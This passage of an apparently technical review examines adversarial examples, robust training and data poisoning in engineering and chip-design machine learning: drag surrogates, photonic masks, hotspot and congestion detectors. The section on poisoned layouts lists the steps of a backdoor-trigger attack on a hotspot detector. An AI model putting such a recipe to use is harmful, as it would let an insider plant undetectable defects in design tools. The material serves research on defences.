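The second reason can't explain much of the shortfall. If friction is a share $q$ of the total drag and doesn't change, a 30% cut in pressure drag lowers the total by $30\% \times (1-q)$. Friction would have to be 42% of the drag for the total to fall by only 17.35%, but the same paper leaves friction out as negligible for cars. If friction were 10% of the drag, the total would still fall by 27%. Unless the optimised shapes greatly increased friction, most of the shortfall comes from pressure predictions that were too favourable.

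The rival methods reached lower drag partly by removing features a car needs. The paper shows bodies smoothed into blobs and wheels absorbed into the chassis, and it notes that featureless shapes meet less air resistance. In those cases, the surrogate correctly predicted that drag would fall, but the designs failed because they were no longer usable cars. A tester who looked only at the simulated drag would have ranked these methods above EPFL's.

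OpenFOAM could not simulate some of the shapes, typically because they were too distorted to mesh. The paper marks these failures in its pictures but doesn't give their number or explain how the averages account for them. How they are counted could change the ranking. If four of ICTM's 20 cars had failed and the 20.98% was the average of the other 16, counting each failure as no improvement would lower it to 16.8%, below EPFL's figure. With only 20 cars per method, differences of two to four points may also be due to chance.

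The correction slows the drift but doesn't stop it. At a predicted cut of 30%, EPFL's cars were at a distance of 89.1 from real ones. The largest distance for any rival's cars at a cut of 10% was 84.9.

### A narrower search with a smaller error

Leibovici, Kovachki and colleagues (2026), in *CANTO*, got much closer agreement between surrogate and simulator. Their surrogate takes as input the smooth surface patches that engineers draw in design software. They used it to optimise the Ahmed body, a simplified car shape and common aerodynamics benchmark. Six dimensions, such as length, width and the height of the sloping rear, define each design. The optimiser had to keep all six within the range of the dataset, the volume above a set minimum, and the lift coefficient at or below 0.05.

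The researchers then simulated the optimised designs with the setup that had produced the training data. Across nine volume limits, the optimised designs had 4.4% to 20.4% less drag than the best design in the dataset that met the same limits. The surrogate's predictions were within 2.2% of the simulated values, and the designs also met the lift limit in simulation.

The small errors still tend to make the designs look better than they are, as one would expect when an optimiser chooses them. Two of the volume limits led to the same design, leaving eight different designs, and seven of these had more drag in the simulation than the surrogate predicted. The average excess over all eight was about 1.2%, too little to cancel any of the gains.

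Restricting the search to six dimensions probably helped a great deal. Values within the permitted range define an ordinary closed body, so the optimiser is unlikely to produce an invalid solid, and 400 training simulations cover six dimensions far better than 836 cars cover 2,048. The surrogate also predicts friction as well as pressure, which removes the mismatch in the EPFL comparison. We can't tell how much each of these advantages contributed, because the two studies use different surrogates and different shapes. The restriction also prevents the optimiser from finding any shape outside the six-dimensional family.

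Checking a few designs with the simulation is slow but practical. The simulation takes about 48 hours per design, compared with about 75 seconds for a full prediction from the surrogate, so checking eight designs takes 16 days one after another, or two days in parallel.

### Machining, casting and 3D printing

Neither agreement with a flow simulation nor resemblance to the training shapes shows that a part can be made. The EPFL cars come from ShapeNet, a public collection of 3D models, and the researchers scaled each one to fit the same box. The optimised shapes therefore have no physical size, but many manufacturing limits are lengths. A wall with a thickness of 1% of the car's length would be 45 millimetres thick on a 4.5-metre car and 2 millimetres thick on a 20-centimetre toy.

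The resemblance scores also describe whole sets of shapes, but a flaw in one place can make a part impossible to produce. Each process has its own limits:

- In machining, the cutting tool has to reach every surface, and it can't cut an inside corner sharper than its own radius.
- In casting with a reusable mould, the mould has to come off the part without catching on it.
- In 3D printing, walls need a minimum thickness, steep overhangs may need temporary supports, and a sealed cavity can trap unused material.

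An engineer can write such limits down as tests. Suppose one half of a mould comes off in direction $d$, and $n$ is the outward direction at a point on the surface that this half forms. The wall has to taper by a small angle $\delta$ so that the mould doesn't scrape along it:

$$n \cdot d \ge \sin\delta$$

With a taper of 2 degrees, the right-hand side is 0.035. A wall parallel to $d$ gives 0 and fails. A straight line from the point in direction $d$ must also not hit the part again. The taper condition varies smoothly with the shape, so an optimiser can include it as a penalty. The line test gives only a yes or no, so it suits rejecting finished candidates better.

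The EPFL paper reports no test against manufacturing limits. Its stiffness experiments also use a fairly coarse grid, 64 cells across. On a chair one metre high, each cell would be about 16 millimetres wide, so the calculation couldn't properly represent a thin panel or a screw hole.

### Photonic designs that lithography cannot reproduce

Photonic chips carry light through tiny patterns etched into a material such as silicon. Optimisers can find irregular patterns that outperform hand-drawn ones. In simulation, the light behaves as intended as long as the chip matches the drawing. *PRISM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the chip differs from the drawing.

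They passed the designs through a "virtual foundry", a simulation of lithography and etching that they had adjusted to match microscope images of an earlier chip. They then recalculated the transmission, the share of light that reaches each output. The yield in the table is the share of simulated chips that keep at least 80% of the designed performance when exposure, focus and etching vary. The lithography uses 193-nanometre light, as many factories do.

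| Device | Designed transmission | Printed as drawn | Yield | With a corrected mask | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bend | 0.964 | 0.755 | 51% | 0.963 | 100% |
| Crossing | 0.948 | 0.718 | 11% | 0.944 | 100% |
| One-way device, forward direction | 0.948 | 0.384 | 0% | 0.886 | 90% |
| Wavelength splitter, two outputs | 0.973 and 0.973 | 0.215 and 0.131 | 0% | 0.838 and 0.676 | 54% |

Six of the eight devices in the full set had zero yield when printed as drawn. Writing the patterns with an electron beam instead preserved most of them, but this method is too slow and expensive for mass production. Whether a design can be built therefore depends on the process.

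A program corrects the masks, concentrating on the parts of the pattern that most affect the light. Setting a minimum feature size helped with some designs, but only in combination with this correction. For a wavelength splitter 8 micrometres square, Zhou and colleagues raised the minimum from 50 to 300 nanometres. Both versions lost most of their light when printed as drawn, so a geometric limit alone would have allowed designs that fail in the process model. After correction, the 300-nanometre version sent 0.907 and 0.857 of the light to its outputs, compared with 0.708 and 0.512 for the 50-nanometre version. The larger minimum gave no such clear gain for a 5-micrometre splitter.

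No factory made these chips, and the recovered yields may be optimistic. The correction program uses its own small lithography model, and the version that worked best at 193 nanometres uses the same type of optical equations as the virtual foundry. A real factory might differ from both. Zhou and colleagues also say that their final clean-up doesn't guarantee that a mask obeys every design rule.

### Objects that a rigid-body simulator cannot tell apart

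Simulators that aren't learned models can also have this weakness. Robotics engineers often use rigid-body simulators, which treat objects as infinitely stiff. These simulators represent an object using only its outer surface and ten numbers for its mass, centre of mass and resistance to rotation. Objects with different interiors can share all ten numbers. For example, a light rod 4 metres long could have a 1-kilogram weight 1 metre from the centre on each side. A second such rod could have 1.5 kilograms at the centre and 0.25 kilograms at each end. Both carry 2 kilograms, balance at the middle and resist being turned end over end equally.

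*Rigid Body Adversarial Attacks* (Ramakrishnan, Levin and Jacobson, 2025) searches for interiors that make the largest difference in reality. It divides each object into small cells and adjusts the stiffness, density and presence of material in each cell, while keeping the outer surface the same and matching the ten numbers for mass, centre of mass and inertia almost exactly. The optimiser maximises the distance between the final positions of the altered and original objects in a simulation that allows them to deform.

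A model rabbit that should have fallen into a bin bounced off the rim, and a stack of blocks that should have survived a collision fell over. The researchers confirmed these results in PolyFEM, a separate simulator for deformable objects, so the effect doesn't depend on the program used to design the objects.

It is less clear whether anyone could build these objects. Their materials could be as stiff as a common plastic or tungsten carbide, or anything in between, and their density could range from that of a light plastic to that of lead. Each value is realistic by itself, but the limits allow a material as stiff as tungsten carbide and less dense than water, which no supplier sells. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the materials may not exist and that they don't know how hard the objects would be to manufacture. They propose choosing from a library of real materials instead.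 That would rule out impossible combinations, but someone would still have to join the different materials inside a sealed object.

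## Training models on verified adversarial inputs

An engineer who retrains a hotspot detector on the layouts that fooled it needs to simulate them first, because the change that fooled the detector may also have removed the hotspot. Labelling a repaired layout as a hotspot teaches the detector to reject a design that would print properly. Without simulation, about one in six of the layouts that fooled Liu's smaller detector would get the wrong label.

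### Attack, simulate, retrain

Liu and colleagues repeat a loop of four steps:

1. Run the white-box attack on every training hotspot that the detector recognises.
2. Simulate the layouts that fool the detector.
3. Add the ones that are still hotspots to the training data, with that label.
4. Retrain the detector on the enlarged set.

Round one added the 1,725 confirmed layouts mentioned earlier, made from 2,070 recognised hotspots, to the 2,774 hotspots already in the training data. In round two, the retrained detector recognised 3,910 of the resulting 4,499 hotspots, and these yielded another 2,141 confirmed layouts.

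The team chose the white-box attack because it is faster. At the average times they report, it takes about five hours for 2,070 clips, while the black-box attack would take more than eight days.

| Detector | Detector fooled | Shapes added (average) | Time per clip (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7% | 5.3 | 8.6 s |
| After round one | 73.6% | 7.3 | 18.2 s |
| After round two | 37.2% | 7.2 | 22.9 s |

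The detector's overall accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hotspots and on other clips, stayed at 73%, so it didn't gain this resistance by labeling every clip a hotspot.

These rates may include layouts that were no longer defective, because the team simulated the layouts that went into the training data but reports no simulation of the test layouts that fooled the retrained detectors. At the 3% repair rate per added shape estimated earlier, the verified rates would be roughly 59% after round one and 30% after round two. The round-two training counts (2,141 out of 3,910, or 55%) support the 59% estimate. A buyer could therefore expect the twice-retrained detector to approve about 50 of every 100 hotspots under attack, compared with 89 for the original. More than half of those 50 would be missed even without an attack.

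The test also used the same attack and settings as the training. The paper gives no black-box result for the retrained networks, and the black-box attack might again find good shapes that the gradient ranking misses. The 37.2% figure may therefore overstate how well the networks resist an attacker who searches longer.

### Smoothing the loss in legal directions

Pan and colleagues change the training objective instead of the training data. Their method builds on curvature regularisation, which penalises a network if its loss bends sharply near a training example. If $\ell(x)$ is the loss on a clip $x$, the penalty compares the gradient at $x$ with the gradient after a small step $hz$:

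$$L(x) = \big\|\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\big\|^2$$

If the loss rises linearly along the step, its gradient is the same at both ends and the penalty is zero. If the gradient changes a lot, a modest change to the clip can raise the loss far above the linear estimate from the gradient at $x$. Training minimises $\ell(x) + \lambda L(x)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The standard version takes the direction $z$ from the signs of the gradient, as in the one-step attack on images, so it may brighten or darken any pixel. Pan's team use the design rules instead:

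$$z' = \frac{m_i - m_r}{\|m_i - m_r\|}$$

The mask $m_i$ is 1 wherever an attacker could legally insert an assist feature, and $m_r$ is 1 on existing assist features, which an attacker could remove. For three pixels, one in legal empty space, one in an existing assist feature and one in a via, $m_i = (1, 0, 0)$ and $m_r = (0, 1, 0)$, so $z'$ is about $(0.71, -0.71, 0)$. The step brightens the empty pixel, darkens the assist feature pixel and leaves the via pixel unchanged.

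This step is tiny on a real clip, which has about 4.2 million pixels. With $h = 1$, if the masks cover a quarter of the clip and the denominator is the vector's Euclidean length, each pixel in the masks changes by about 0.001. The penalty therefore measures the effect of a faint grey tint over all the legal areas at once, which is very different from adding a few whole rectangles.

This method needs no altered layouts, so there are none to simulate or label. A related weakness is that smoothing discourages the network from changing its answer when an assist feature appears, even though the feature sometimes does repair the hotspot.

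Pan's team tested four training methods with the group gradient attack, allowing up to 20 changes per clip. The figures are averages over four groups of 100 hotspots.

| Training | Hotspots found before attack | Hotspots found under attack | Reported attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.3% | 43.8% | 40.8% |
| Adversarial training | 69.0% | 59.5% | 44.0% |
| Standard curvature penalty | 82.0% | 63.0% | 23.1% |
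| Rule-guided curvature penalty | 85.0% | 69.0% | 18.8% |

The paper's headline 53.9% reduction in attack success is relative, as the rate fell from 40.8% to 18.8%, or 22 percentage points. The 12.1% gain in accuracy is also a relative change, in ROC-AUC, which rose from 0.786 to 0.881 under attack. ROC-AUC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen hotspot higher than a randomly chosen clip without one. On unaltered clips, the share of hotspots found rose by 10.7 points, but the paper doesn't give the corresponding false alarm rate.

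All these success rates are raw, because Pan's team describe no simulation after the attack, and this may make the defence look weaker than it is. In the two examples they show, the attacker needed more changes to fool the rule-guided detector, and each extra change could accidentally repair the hotspot.

The result for adversarial training seems to contradict Liu's. Pan's team added 750 altered layouts, about 15% of the number of hotspots in the training set, and describe no simulation to confirm their labels. They conclude that this failed to make the detector more robust. But the share of hotspots it detected fell from 69.0% to 59.5% under attack, which means the attack hid about 14% of the hotspots it had recognised, not the reported 44%. The same calculation reproduces the reported rates for the other three methods almost exactly. If 14% is correct, the attack succeeded least often against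 adversarial training, although the detector still found fewer hotspots than with either curvature penalty. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the experiment can't show whether unsimulated labels did any harm.

### Congestion predictors trained on moved cells

Holtz and Cheng trained congestion predictors on batches in which their attack had moved cells in half of the placements. The table gives the similarity between the predicted and true congestion maps for the convolutional network.

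| Change to the placement | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.804 | 0.797 |
| Random 1% of cells | 0.797 | 0.712 |
| 5%, chosen to lower the predicted score | 0.515 | 0.618 |
| 5%, chosen to raise the error | 0.433 | 0.719 |

Robust training also stopped the attacker from making congestion seem to vanish. With 1% of the cells moved, the predicted score stayed at 0.011 instead of falling to 0.0012.

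But the robust network performs worse on harmless random moves, and in every row its similarity is below 0.8, the standard that Holtz and Cheng cite. It is uncertain how much robust training worsens results on unchanged placements, because the paper lists the same error and similarity, to four decimal places, for the robust convolutional network and the robust graph network, which looks like a copying mistake.

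Training on a moved placement also requires a correct congestion map for that placement. Holtz and Cheng appear to reuse the original map, so if some moves changed the routes, the network trained on incorrect maps.

### Whether cheap, unrealistic examples are enough

Checking every example takes a lot of work, which is unnecessary if impossible examples train the model just as well. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this on three kinds of task in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They trained models on either unrealistic or realistic examples, then attacked them with realistic ones. The table shows the share of these attacks that each model classified correctly, for one dataset from each kind of task.

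| Task | Cheap examples | Realistic examples | No extra training | Trained on cheap | Trained on realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | Feature changes that ignore the constraints | Feature changes that obey them | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Offensive tweets | Misspelt words | Synonyms | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Windows malware | Feature changes that ignore the constraints | Edited programs that still run | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

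Training on the easily generated examples gave full protection for botnet traffic, although none of those examples satisfied the constraints. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs less than training on realistic examples did. The easily generated examples helped a little for text and hardly at all for malware.

The malware results are the most relevant to design objects. The researchers also tried a search that satisfied every feature constraint they had written down but did not produce a working program. Training on its output left the model at 75.8%, slightly below where it started, and raising the number of examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. In this case, obeying constraints on the features was no substitute for altering the object itself. Realism also added the most time here, since a realistic example took 45 seconds to make and an unrealistic one took 0.002 seconds.

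Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing how the two kinds of example change an input. The cosine similarity between the changes, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, was 0.88 to 0.97 for the botnet data. It was only 0.39 for malware, where the realistic changes were also far larger. In the botnet data, both attacks changed the same feature most, a count of bytes sent from one network port.

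This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The text examples had similarities of about 0.9, as high as some of the botnet data, yet the easily generated ones gave only partial protection, which the researchers attribute to their clustering in a smaller region. The malware comparison is also complicated because the model was a random forest, which has no gradient. The researchers therefore made the gradient-based examples on a separate neural network, and some of those may have been poor examples for the forest whether or not they were realistic.

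None of the three tasks involves manufacturing, but Pan's results offer some evidence from chip design. The rule-guided curvature penalty reduced attack success by 22 points, while the standard penalty, which ignores the design rules, reduced it by 17.7. The 4.3-point difference could be due to chance, because there were only about 330 recognised hotspots per method. So the design rules may add little to this kind of training.

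The simulation is still necessary, because a layout with the wrong label teaches the network something false even if the layout is legal. An illegal layout with the right label may still be useful for training. The edits to text and traffic in these experiments were unlikely to change the correct answer, but adding an assist feature sometimes does. An engineer who wants to save time could relax the design rules and keep the simulation. Before doing so, she could compare a few hundred quickly generated changes with verified ones to see whether they point in similar directions.

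### Poisoned layouts that pass every check

A training set can contain only legal, correctly labelled layouts and still corrupt the detector. Liu, Tan and colleagues, in *Poisoning the (Data) Well in ML-Based CAD*, consider a dishonest designer inside a company whose layouts become training data. The designer can't alter the training program or the labels. The attack works as follows:

1. Choose a small metal shape that already occurs in the company's layouts, such as a cross. This is the trigger.
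2. Add it at a fixed position to clips that are not hotspots.
3. Discard any clip that now breaks a design rule or that the simulation classifies as a hotspot.
4. Submit the rest with their correct label, "no hotspot".

The network learns to associate the trigger with "no hotspot". When the designer later adds the same shape to a real hotspot, the detector misses it. With poisoned clips equal to about 4% of the clean training data, the detector missed 97% of hotspots containing the trigger. It still performed normally on clips without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

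The longer study, *Training Data Poisoning in ML-CAD* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2020), varied the amount of poisoned data. At 3%, the attack succeeded nearly every time, while 0.05% had almost no effect. The attack also worked with a second trigger, with both triggers at once and on several other types of network. These rates appear to be measured on verified inputs, because the researchers describe the same simulation filter for the hotspots that carry the trigger.

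Liu and colleagues point out that simulating the training data again doesn't help, because every label is correct. The attacker has already run the checks that a careful defender would run. Those checks judge one layout at a time, but the harm comes from a pattern across the whole set, in which the trigger at that position always appears with the same label. At a 3% poisoning rate, more than 5,000 clips contain the same shape in the same place. Counting shapes by position and label might expose them, though an attacker could respond by varying the position. When Liu and colleagues plotted the data, the poisoned clips didn't stand out.

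The defence proposed with this attack is to split the training data by designer, train a separate network on each part and take a majority vote. With three designers, one of them dishonest, this cut the attack's success rate to between 7% and 15%. Much of the remaining success is probably due to ordinary classification error. The poisoned network always votes "no hotspot", so a hotspot goes undetected if either of the other two misses it. If each misses 5% independently, that happens about 10% of the time. The defence requires records of who made each layout, and it fails if most of the networks are trained on dishonest designers' data.

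The researchers also argue that defences against altered inputs don't work on backdoors because the mechanisms differ. That may not hold for the loop of attack and retraining, though neither study tests this. A search that tries whole shapes at many positions could well find the trigger, because no other single shape would change the detector's answer so reliably. The confirmed layouts would then give the network training examples of hotspots that contain the trigger.

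The retraining loop could create a milder shortcut of its own. Every layout it adds to the training data contains extra assist features and is a hotspot, so the network might learn that unusual assist features mean "hotspot". The added features vary in size and position, which makes this shortcut harder to learn than a fixed trigger. An engineer could test for it by adding random legal rectangles to clips that print well, simulating the results to confirm that they still print well, and counting the network's false alarms. She could also add the layouts that the attack repaired, which Liu's loop discards, to the training data with the correct label, "no hotspot".
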